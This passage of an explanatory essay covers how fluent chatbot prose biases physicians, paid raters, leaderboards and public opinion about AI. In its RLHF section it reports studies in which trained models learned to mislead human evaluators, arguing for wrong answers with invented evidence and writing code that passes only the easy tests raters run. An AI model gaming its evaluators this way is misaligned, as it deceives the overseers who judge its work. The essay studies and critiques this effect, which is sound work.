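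Physicians did better when they got new information about which answers to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the assessments of three other LLMs. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light helped more, but only the traffic light could have indicated which cases to recheck.

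A physician who doubts a diagnosis can stop and compare it with years of medical training. The tenant has no similar knowledge of deposits, so stopping to think about the thirty-day deadline does not help them check it unless the chatbot has linked to the relevant section of the statute.

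## Polish in the human ratings that train and rank models

People who rate chatbot answers for a developer may find them as hard to check as the tenant finds the thirty-day deadline. If raters prefer well-written answers and miss the errors in them, training on their ratings will push chatbots towards prose that readers find hard to doubt.

### How ratings become training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) explains how developers use people's judgments to train chatbots. Asking a person about every answer would cost too much, so developers first train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict those judgments, such as which of two answers a person would prefer. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly on the reward model. Unless raters look up the facts, accuracy affects their judgments only as far as they notice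 it.

A common way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer gets a score $r$, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose a rater compares answers about deposits without looking anything up. When two answers are equally accurate, the rater picks the better-written one 80% of the time. When they are equally well written but only one is right, the rater picks the right one 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A second rater has the same taste in prose but reads the statute, and so picks the right answer 90% of the time. If the two preferences simply add up, these scores reproduce the raters' choices:

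| Answer | Score from the rater who can't check | Score from the rater who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Plain and right | 0.20 | 2.20 |
| Polished and wrong | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Polished and right | 1.59 | 3.58 |

The first rater would prefer the polished wrong answer to the plain right one 77% of the time. A chatbot trained on this rater's choices gains 1.39 for writing well and only 0.20 for getting the deadline right. The second rater would prefer the plain right answer 69% of the time.

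Even the first rater gives the top score to an answer that is both polished and right, so an error does not by itself raise the chatbot's score. The problem is worse when accuracy makes an answer look less polished. If the deadline depends on where the tenant lives, and the rater prefers a flat "thirty days" to a paragraph of conditions, the chatbot can raise its score by leaving the conditions out.

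### Good style, missing facts

Early evidence that raters behave like this came from attempts to copy ChatGPT cheaply. In 2023 several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported the copies were nearly as good. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) made their own copies and had 71 crowd workers compare the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

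The researchers then tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with answers in Wikipedia.

| | Smaller model (7 billion parameters) | Larger model (13 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Before imitation | 17 | 20 |
| After imitating ChatGPT's conversations in general | 10 | 15 |
| After imitating its answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31 on this test. General imitation made the models worse at it, but they sounded much more like ChatGPT. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, an imitation model explained a machine-learning method with the same opening overview, list and closing summary as ChatGPT, but the explanation was completely wrong.

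The crowd workers were partly responding to a real improvement, though, because the models often failed to follow instructions before imitation training and stayed on task afterwards. The factual test also used different questions from the ones the workers saw, so the study didn't measure how many false answers they approved. The test required an exact match with a reference answer, so chattier models may have lost some marks for format. Still, people who compared answers side by side could judge a model to be ChatGPT's equal when it scored only half as well on facts.

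Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured the missed errors directly. They gave LLMs hidden instructions to write cautiously or authoritatively, and crowd workers marked the errors in 1,500 answers. The researchers checked a sample of 300 for each type of error themselves. The workers missed more factual errors when the writing was assertive. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers.

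Answers with longer words and more technical language contained fewer factual errors by the researchers' own count, but the workers' estimates hardly changed. The workers followed a misleading feature of the writing and largely ignored one that would have helped them. The researchers knew what they were testing when they checked the answers, so their counts are useful but may be biased.

Other workers rated the answers' overall quality, and more assertive answers tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.68). This could be because assertive answers impress people or because good answers tend to sound assertive. In a separate set of 900 answers, refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A chatbot trained on such ratings would learn to guess rather than decline, which Kalai and colleagues think models also learn from benchmarks.

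### What happens when a model trains on approval

Wen and colleagues trained models on rewards that imitated human judgment. The models answered questions about long stories or wrote short programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and they earned more when they judged correctly. Most of the 35 people who judged the answers were teachers, writers, editors or students, and the ten who judged the programs were students with programming experience.

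| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. On the stories, the trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence.

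In the programming experiment, the model exploited raters' limited testing. Wen and colleagues had noticed that people mostly checked programs by running a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest ones, and it learned to pass tests of that kind. Polish had little to do with the result, because the trained model's programs were harder to read than before.

The results on stories have a serious problem, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer. The code also left the story out of the reward model's input entirely. When they repeated one of the three set-ups with the full stories, a newer model and a few other changes, accuracy rose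 during training from 49% to 72% (guessing would give 50%). When they restored the cuts but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to 50%, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain models in the other two set-ups, so they haven't shown that the whole finding is wrong. But the original set-up amounts to a rater in the numerical example above who gives almost no weight to accuracy, because neither model could tell which answer was right. The experiment shows that training can produce persuasive falsehoods when there is little else to improve. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens when the reward model has access to the relevant facts. Chandna and colleagues accept that the general risk is real, and note that it has already occurred in products that developers optimised on user feedback.

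### Taking style out of a leaderboard

People's preferences also decide how models rank. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard uses the Bradley–Terry equation again, with one score for each model. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group that ran the site added terms for style:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k)}}$$

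Here $\beta$ is a model's strength, $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers on a feature of style, and $\gamma_k$ is how much that feature affects votes. The four features are length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. Each difference is relative to the two answers' total, so twenty extra words matter much more in a 40-word answer than in a 520-word answer. Fitting the equation to the votes estimates how strong each model would look if its answers had the same style as its opponents'.

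Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, while the others ranged from 0.019 to 0.031. If one unit is a standard deviation, an answer that much longer than an otherwise equal rival would win about 56% of the time. This advantage is modest in a single vote, but it moved some models a long way in the rankings.

| Model | Original rank | Rank after controlling for style |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 |
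| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

The two models that fell furthest here were small, cheap versions of larger ones, which fits the idea that style is easier to copy than substance. But LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. A longer answer may win because it shows its reasoning, and the correction would then wrongly lower the model's score.

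AI judges seem to have a similar weakness. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrected an LLM-judged leaderboard by estimating which answer the LLM would prefer if both were equally long. This raised the leaderboard's correlation with Arena's human rankings from 0.94 to 0.98, so the LLM had probably favoured length even more than people did.

A public leaderboard also gives developers a reason to please voters. In April 2025, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version of Llama 4 it entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

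### What has changed since

The most important change is the use of rewards based on a program's check rather than a rater's taste. A correct proof or working code earns the reward however clumsily the model explains it. Wen and colleagues found that a model they trained on actual correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often. A program cannot check advice about a deposit as easily, so raters' preferences are likely to matter more there.

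Better raters are another possible remedy. Hosking and colleagues recommend trained raters with an incentive to be accurate, and Gudibande and colleagues recommend experts in the subject. Incentives alone may not be enough, since evaluators whom Wen and colleagues paid for correct judgments still approved many wrong answers. An expert who already knows the correct answer has a much better chance of catching a mistake.

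Developers can also have AI help the raters, for example by criticising an answer or writing tests for a program. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on such help hasn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors. Replacing the raters with AI doesn't remove the problem. Feuer et al. (*Style Outweighs Substance*, 2025) found that LLM judges gave more weight to style than to factual accuracy and safety. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities improved LLMs' judgments but didn't significantly improve those of crowd workers.

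In the largest recent measurement, Arena had AI search agents check more than two million factual claims from about 170,000 of its own comparisons in 2026. Across models, human preference and factual accuracy had only a weak positive correlation, and most of the models that people liked best lost points as accuracy counted for more. Votes were therefore still a poor guide to accuracy, even though the models were much stronger than those of 2023. The result doesn't show that polish was the reason. People may have preferred answers that were more complete or closer to what they had asked for, and an answer that makes no factual claims can't contain factual errors.

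Outside the search-based comparisons, 87% of the claims were true, and answers contained five claims on average. If errors were independent, about half of the answers with five claims would include at least one false claim. Errors probably cluster, so the real share should be lower, but a voter who can't spot them would still see them often. Accuracy differed only slightly between subjects and was lowest for legal and government questions such as the tenant's.

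Voters also respond to things unrelated to the answer. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a correction in May 2026 for voters' tendency, in one type of comparison, to favour the model on the left. Arena's newer ranking of agents relies partly on what users do, such as downloading a file or asking the model to try again. A download is better evidence than a vote that the work was useful, though a user can download a file with mistakes in it.

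In *Plausibility as Failure*, a small December 2025 study of how people rate chatbot answers, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues had three evaluators assess four chatbots in three rounds of ten, seven and six prompts. They report that evaluators relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser. Evaluators tended to give credit for length and for the number of references, even when the references were poor. When asked about changes in a nonexistent UNESCO charter, one chatbot correctly said that the charter didn't exist but then listed changes anyway, and no evaluator objected.

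All three evaluators belonged to the research team, and the tasks and rating forms changed along with the density of the answers. The study therefore can't show that density caused the shift. It does suggest that academic training and an interest in AI errors aren't enough to keep people from judging by appearance.

### When the better-written answer should win

Preferring polish is sometimes reasonable. If two chatbots give the tenant the correct deadline but one buries it in a page of legal terms, the tenant is right to prefer the other. Arena, discussing its own leaderboard, says style matters because a chatbot has to communicate, but it worries more that good style will hide errors.

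The first rater in the numerical example does nothing wrong by choosing the better-written of two correct answers, but it would be a mistake to choose a wrong answer over a correct one because it is better written. Both kinds of choice contribute to a correlation between style and ratings. Researchers could separate them by varying accuracy and clarity independently across pairs of answers, then measuring how large an error must be before raters stop preferring the clearer answer.

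Sounding certain is also easier to give up than being clear. Hosking and colleagues found that one model, Command 52B, was less assertive than Llama 2 at the same rated quality, so a chatbot can please people while sounding less certain. Arena's combined ranking does not adjust for style and gives factual accuracy a default weight of 25%. A developer could similarly reward the tenant's chatbot for both clear paragraphs and a correct deadline, as long as a person or a tool looks up the statute.

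## What the public believes AI can do

Someone can believe a chatbot's wrong answer about a deposit without believing that chatbots are good at tenancy law. Pollsters ask about general beliefs like the second, but most of their questions can't show whether the public is right. That requires comparing people's beliefs about a specific task with a measurement of how well AI did it at about the same time. For example, in the October 2026 study of voting questions, about 86% of the chatbots' answers were neither wrong nor outdated. Asking voters to estimate that figure would show whether they overestimated or underestimated the chatbots.

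Questions about how people feel about AI don't show what they believe it can do. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024, along with a separate group of AI experts. eWeek reports that 51% of the public were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the 1,013 experts. But a person can be concerned because AI makes mistakes or because it is good enough to take their job.

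Questions about expected benefits also don't directly measure what people believe AI can do. AI Directory (2026), summarising Stanford University's AI Index, reports that 84% of experts and 44% of the public think AI will help medical care over the next 20 years. In October 2026, Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* that its system had correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. Someone could accept Microsoft's result and still expect hospitals to use AI badly, so these figures don't show that most of the public underestimates medical AI. None of these surveys included a question about how often people think AI gets a diagnosis right.

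### How people think chatbots work

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults and weighted the results to represent the country. They published their data, and *How do people think AI works?* (2026) independently analyzes the answers.

| Question | Most accurate answer | Most common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| What do chatbots do? | Write and answer questions with text (86%) | Control robots, or mainly play video games (5% each) |
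| How does AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text (39%) | Programmers wrote rules for it (33%) |
| What does it do when someone asks a question? | Guesses which words should come next (28%) | Looks up the exact answer in a database (45%) |
| What is a "hallucination"? | AI making things up (51%) | AI creating images in its mind (21%) |

The analysis suggests that people who think of a chatbot as a database are likely to trust it too much, because they think its answers are verified facts. That is plausible, but the survey didn't measure whether these people trusted chatbots more than other people did. The same misconception could make people underestimate AI, since a database can't prove a new theorem. Correcting it may not help much, since Chen and colleagues' video about next-word prediction hardly changed how often people accepted an LLM's answers.

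The "most accurate" answer about databases is also incomplete, because many chatbots now search the web before they reply. A respondent who had seen this might reasonably have chosen the option about looking things up.

The question about hallucinations partly tests vocabulary. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a book may never have heard the technical term for it, so not all of the 49% who missed the question think chatbots never make things up.

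### How far people trust the answers

Surveys about trust come closer to measuring how reliable people think AI is. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries in June and July 2025. Half of those who had seen AI-generated answers in search results said they trusted those answers. In the United States, Pew Research Center found that 53% of people who had seen AI summaries in search results had at least some trust in the information, but only 6% trusted it a lot.

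Someone who reports "some trust" might think 95% of the answers are right, or 60%. Some trust is also reasonable when a source is usually right, as chatbots were in Arena's fact-checks. These polls therefore don't show that the public overestimates everyday reliability. The evidence for that comes from experiments, such as Steyvers's and Kim's, in which people accepted specific wrong answers.

A better survey question would have people estimate how many out of 100 AI answers to a certain kind of question are correct. None of these surveys included such a question, so their results can't show how far the average person's estimate is from the truth.

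When explaining their trust in AI, the Reuters Institute's respondents mentioned its speed, its convenience, and the vast amount of information it brings together. Speed is part of conversational polish. Few people would name good prose as a reason even if it influenced them, so these answers can't rule out an effect of fluency.

Many respondents said they verify answers about health or politics, but only a third of those who had seen AI search answers said they always or often click on the links. They may overstate how often they do, as Kim and colleagues' participants did. According to PPC Land's *Public trust in AI-generated news remains low despite rising usage*, 46% of those who trusted the answers clicked through, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. Distrust therefore doesn't seem to prompt clicking, and people who distrust an AI summary may scroll past it.

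### Forecasts that can be checked

The best evidence about what people believe AI can do comes from their forecasts of measurable events. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has collected such forecasts from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that the institute gives participants background information about each question and rewards them for accuracy.

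In August and September 2025, 277 experts and 1,022 members of the public on LEAP's panel estimated when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of very hard problems in mathematics (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). The experts gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 20% by 2030, and the public's estimates were similar. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution, found by about 10,000 AI agents, to the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026).

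That looks like a large underestimate, but one event is weak evidence of poor calibration, because things with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Some low forecasts may also have reflected the prize's rules more than doubts about AI's ability. Several participants pointed out that the rules require at least two years between publishing a solution and awarding the prize, which they thought made the early dates almost impossible.

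Experts, who knew how these systems work and had studied their results, were no better at foreseeing this than the public, who mostly knew them as chatbots. Fluent conversation is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the public didn't expect it.

On other questions, the public expected less of AI than experts did. *Introducing LEAP* reports that 23% of experts but only 6% of the public predicted that AI would master FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. A typical problem in the set might take a mathematics PhD student several days. An AI has since solved a famous problem far harder than that, although solving one problem is different from passing a whole benchmark.

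The panel also predicted progress in software. METR measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), participants estimated in April and May 2026 when AI would succeed at eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

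All three groups gave much closer answers about the near future. The longest such task at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. By the end of 2026, the public expected this to reach 3 hours, and experts expected 3.4. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The public's two answers are hard to reconcile. They imply that the length would double in about eight months but then take more than ten years to grow from three hours to eight, which is less than one and a half further doublings. Some people may have expected progress to slow sharply. Others may have stayed close to the recent figures when answering the first question and relied on a general impression of AI for the second.

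### Where experts and the public differ

Across the first three waves of LEAP, the public predicted less progress than experts in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. Not all of these differences are about capability. For example, the median member of the public predicted that AI would assist with 10% of American working hours in 2030, while the median expert predicted 18%. Someone could think AI is very capable and still doubt that offices will change so quickly.

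The wording of a question can also make people seem to hold a belief they may not hold. The institute asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the "rapid" progress scenario. It first reported their answer, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. Readers pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, and the institute corrected its report.

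Despite these gaps, the public expects AI to keep improving. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median member of the public expected substantial advances by 2030, as did the median economist, AI company employee, policy researcher and accurate forecaster. beSpacific reports that the public sample had 401 people and that the study ran from October 2025 to February 2026.

The public seems slow to change its mind. In 2025 and again nine months later, LEAP participants predicted AI's importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public. The public's smaller shift would make sense if weak and strong models sound alike in conversation. It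 could equally mean that most people hadn't heard about the new results, or didn't think those results would change much outside laboratories.

LEAP's public sample isn't typical, because it consists largely of people who had taken an active part in earlier studies. The institute weights their answers to match the population's age, education, politics and other characteristics, but weighting can't correct for their interest in forecasting. In spring 2026, 42% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 16% of adults in a national survey that February expected a positive effect on society over the same period. Differences in wording may explain part of that gap. If LEAP's participants are more enthusiastic than most people, the wider public may expect even less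 of AI than they do.

### The AI effect

People can also discount AI achievements they know about. The "AI effect" is the tendency to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. A saying known as Tesler's theorem defines AI as "whatever hasn't been done yet". When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said it relied on brute-force calculation instead of understanding. Reading printed text and recognising speech were once central problems in AI, but most people now think of them as ordinary phone features.

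People who deny that a machine is intelligent may still judge its capability accurately. Someone could have denied that Deep Blue was intelligent and still bet on it to win. People also learned from Deep Blue that a machine can play superb chess by searching through enormous numbers of moves, so it was reasonable to reconsider what chess ability shows about intelligence.

People who dismiss an AI achievement misjudge capability when they then expect the machine to fail at the next task. Some LEAP participants may have done this in 2025. AI systems had just won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and one mathematician objected that Olympiad problems are "solvable with known techniques", whereas a Millennium problem can take up a whole career. The distinction was correct, but it turned out to be a poor guide to how long AI would need to progress from Olympiad problems to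 Millennium problems.

No survey here measured how common this is among the public. Gottfried and colleagues found that only about 3 to 4% of Americans think first of search engines when they think of AI, while about three in ten think of chatbots. That fits the idea that technology stops being called AI once it is familiar, but the difference may also arise because chatbots are newer and much more in the news. A direct test would ask the same people, before and after an AI milestone, whether the task requires intelligence and whether AI will be able to do a harder one.

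### Knowing less and using AI more

People's willingness to use AI can be a misleading sign of how capable they think it is, according to Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. In several studies, people who scored lower on multiple-choice tests of AI literacy were more willing to use AI. Most people the researchers asked expected the opposite, and all 36 executives at an insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who know more about AI.

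In one study, 1,000 online participants took a 17-question test and rated on seven-point scales how capable AI is of seven tasks, including composing a song, writing a news article and piloting a plane. Those who scored lower were more receptive to AI products, but they rated AI as less capable and feared it more. The effects were small. On average, someone with five fewer correct answers rated AI's capability about 0.35 points lower and was about 0.2 points more receptive to it.

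According to Tully and colleagues, people who don't know how AI works are more drawn to it because they are more likely to feel awe and agree that it "seems magical". But in another study, people who knew more about AI were keener to use it than people who knew less when the task didn't seem to need distinctively human qualities.

Careless answers could produce a similar pattern. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on the test and land near the middle of the rating scales on average. They will seem keen on AI for tasks that most people would rather give to a human, and reluctant to use it for tasks that most people would give to a machine. Attention checks should have removed some of these participants. This explanation fits less well with a comparison of 27 countries, which also found that people were more receptive to AI in countries with less AI expertise. The relationship weakened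 but remained after the researchers adjusted for differences in wealth, health and education.

Even if the explanation is uncertain, rising use is poor evidence that people think AI is becoming more capable. Capability ratings also can't show who is right, because a phrase like "capable of driving a car" doesn't specify the car, the roads or how often it may crash.

### Whether conversation is the cause

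In the Searchlight data, regular chatbot users gave much the same answers as people who had never tried one, though the two groups should differ if talking to chatbots gives people false beliefs about AI. Among regular users, 27% knew that chatbots predict words and 44% chose the database answer, almost the same as in the whole sample. Users were slightly less likely than non-users to know what a hallucination is (49% versus 52%), but that gap is within the margin of error, which was 3.2 points for the full sample and would be larger for each group. Frequent users did better on the question of how AI learns to write.

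Talking with chatbots doesn't seem to teach people much about how they work, and there is little sign that it misleads them either. The survey didn't cover whether it changes people's beliefs about what chatbots can do.

The comparison is also hard to interpret because beliefs affect who becomes a user. About half of American adults never use chatbots, and Gottfried and colleagues report that most of these non-users give possible inaccuracy as one reason. If users think chatbots are more accurate than non-users do, that could be because sceptics avoid them.

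Chatbot use is a poor guide to attitudes toward AI, as differences by age show. In February 2026, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. Yet 48% of the younger group expected AI to harm society, compared with 35% of the older group. Frequent conversation with chatbots evidently doesn't make people optimistic about AI, although pessimists may still think it extremely capable.

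There is even less data on heavy and light users. In one of Tully and colleagues' studies, 401 people reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the previous six months, and those who reported more use knew less about AI. This shows that use doesn't guarantee knowledge, but careless answers are a particular worry here, since most people rarely used these tools and random clicking would look like frequent use. None of the surveys compared heavy and light users' estimates of how well AI does a specific task. An experiment could test whether use changes these estimates by giving randomly chosen non-users a chatbot for a month and asking for their estimates before and after.

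### News, film and older systems

People may get their beliefs about AI from the news, but many may see little detailed coverage. When Pew Research Center analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, about six in ten had visited a search page with an AI-generated summary, while visits to in-depth content about AI were relatively rare. Browsing records miss television and conversations with friends, but these results suggest that many people know AI better from short AI-generated summaries than from reports on what the strongest systems can do.

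Films have some influence on how people picture AI. About one in ten Americans think first of robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Such films could lead people to overestimate today's systems, or to be unimpressed by any machine less capable than those on screen. Advertising could also affect people's beliefs, as Chen and colleagues' companion video did. None of the surveys examined whether people's beliefs about specific tasks were related to the films or advertisements they had seen.

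Past experience with weaker systems may be the best explanation for why people underestimate AI. The Reuters Institute found that many people use even the most popular chatbots only monthly, or have tried them just once or twice. Someone who stopped using ChatGPT in 2023 can remember it accurately and still badly underestimate current systems.

Experts can also misjudge what AI can do. In July 2025, Newsday described an audiologist, Courtney Thayer, who uses AI to draft emails but avoids it for medical advice because she has seen chatbots give false information about subjects she had studied for years. Her caution was reasonable, and Microsoft's diagnostic results don't prove her wrong, because an ordinary chatbot may do much worse than a specialised system. But someone who stops asking medical questions after a bad experience won't notice if the answers improve.

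To separate these influences, pollsters would have to ask people which system they last used, when they used it and what for, and where else they had heard about AI. They could then ask how often people think a current system succeeds at tasks for which researchers have already measured the success rate, such as diagnosing a difficult case or giving the right deadline for returning a deposit.

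## From public belief to oversight demands and policy

If people form their opinions of AI mainly by talking to chatbots, and fluent conversation misleads them, the rules they ask for could rest on a mistake. That argument needs three claims to be true:

1. People misjudge what AI can do, or how reliably it does it, because of how chatbots converse.
2. Their beliefs about AI affect how much oversight they want.
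3. The oversight they want affects policy.

Experiments show that people often accept well-written falsehoods, which supports part of claim 1. But the public expected slower progress than AI experts did, and nobody has shown that conversation is the reason. People seem to overestimate AI in some ways and underestimate it in others, and these errors could push their views on oversight in opposite directions.

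### Believing AI is powerful and believing it is reliable

Knowing that people overestimate AI isn't enough to predict what oversight they will want. Someone who thinks AI could soon take most office jobs has a reason to want strict rules. That person could easily also think AI's answers are almost always right, and so have less reason to want a human to check them. The tenant, for example, could vote for a candidate who promises to regulate the strongest systems and still send the landlord a chatbot's deadline without checking it.

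Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, come closest to separating the two beliefs. They analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support both soft measures, such as slowing AI development, and strong ones, such as bans. People who trusted AI technologies, or the companies that make them, were less likely to support restrictions, while those who trusted the government were more likely to.

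This pattern fits both predictions, but perceived risk and trust are not quite beliefs about capability. A person may consider AI risky because it is powerful, or because it makes mistakes and employers use it anyway. The survey also can't show which opinion came first, since a general dislike of regulation may lead someone to play down the risks.

Some experimental evidence suggests that alarm about AI raises support for regulating it. Bullock and colleagues cite a study by Heinrich and Witko (2024) in which presenting AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. These people are probably not the ones most misled by a chatbot's fluent writing.

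The evidence on reliability mostly concerns what people want for their own tasks. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about everyday life and work, higher trust in AI was associated with about three times the odds of preferring a more automated option. Once the analysis included trust and other factors, neither a person's general attitude to AI nor the expected consequences for other people's well-being had a significant effect. The result for well-being is a little worrying, because oversight laws matter most when a mistake harms someone other than the user. Still, a person can delegate their own chores to AI and want a human to decide their benefit claim.

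People who check less may also have good reasons. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described checking AI's work more when the stakes were high and less when they were short of time or confident in the system. Repeated success made further checks seem less worthwhile. Checking less after repeated success is sensible if people can recognise a failure. But if a chatbot is right 80% of the time and the user notices only a quarter of its errors, it will appear to be right 95% of the time. By making errors harder to spot, fluency could reduce the demand for checks even among people who never take good prose as a sign of truth.

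### What happened as people started using chatbots

Demand for oversight of AI rose in Switzerland as chatbots spread, although it should have fallen if conversation made people trust AI and trust made them want less oversight. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 1,514 people surveyed in early 2022 with those of another 1,488 asked the same questions in the summer of 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. The questions covered seven kinds of decision that AI might make or assist with.

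| | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI "not acceptable at all" | 23% | 30% |
| Only humans should decide | 18% | 26% |

This doesn't show that chatbots made people warier. News coverage of AI and parliamentary activity on it also rose steeply, and there was no comparison group unaffected by the boom. The survey's introduction gave voice assistants, self-driving cars and recommendation systems as examples of AI, so many respondents may not have been thinking of ChatGPT. But if using chatbots made people more relaxed about oversight, other influences outweighed that effect.

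*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that members of the public who used generative AI more were less supportive of banning AI with subjective experience and less likely to think such systems would be dangerous. This is compatible with the Swiss result, because a population can become more worried overall while its heaviest users remain the least worried. People who already like AI are also more likely to use it, so using it may not be what makes them less worried.

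People can want less AI for reasons unrelated to how good they think it is. In the survey experiment *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), 49% of 3,594 people said their government should use less AI, and 19% said it should use more. Participants also tended to agree that anonymous forces beyond their control make the decisions that affect their lives, with an average agreement of 5.07 out of 7. Someone who feels this way might object to a machine making decisions even if its decisions were always correct.

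*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), which maps how beliefs about AI are related in a 2023 German survey, acknowledges that researchers know relatively little about how people put these views together. An experiment could help by giving one group accurate news of AI's achievements, another accurate error rates for everyday questions, and a third both, then asking all three groups separate questions about limits on the strongest systems and human checks on ordinary decisions. None of the studies above varied beliefs about AI's achievements and its everyday errors in this way.

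### What Americans say they want

In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 American adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% held that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. A quarter thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

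The published results don't show how capable or reliable these people thought AI was, and "too fast" could mean too fast for the law, for workers or for safety. One respondent's explanation does involve a belief about capability. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), fears losing his job and imagines "a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" on the interstate. A chat about deposits contains no evidence about whether AI can drive a truck, so his fear probably has another source.

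Other polls also show both use and concern growing. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that Americans were using AI more but thought worse of it, and that a slight majority thought it was developing faster than they had expected. According to Pew Research Center (2026), roughly one in four adults use chatbots daily, yet most think the technology is moving too fast and expect it to endanger their private data.

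Familiarity with AI isn't consistently related to these worries. In a May 2026 survey, CBS News (2026) found that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and suggested that this might be because younger people know AI better. Quinnipiac found that the youngest adults were the most pessimistic about jobs. If conversation with chatbots strongly shaped this belief, the two polls should at least agree on whether younger people are more or less pessimistic.

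Voters' strong agreement on caution gives lawmakers little guidance. Fox News found that eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to AI, but they split almost evenly over whether the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%) or Congress (24%) should oversee it. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI.

### The 2026 midterms

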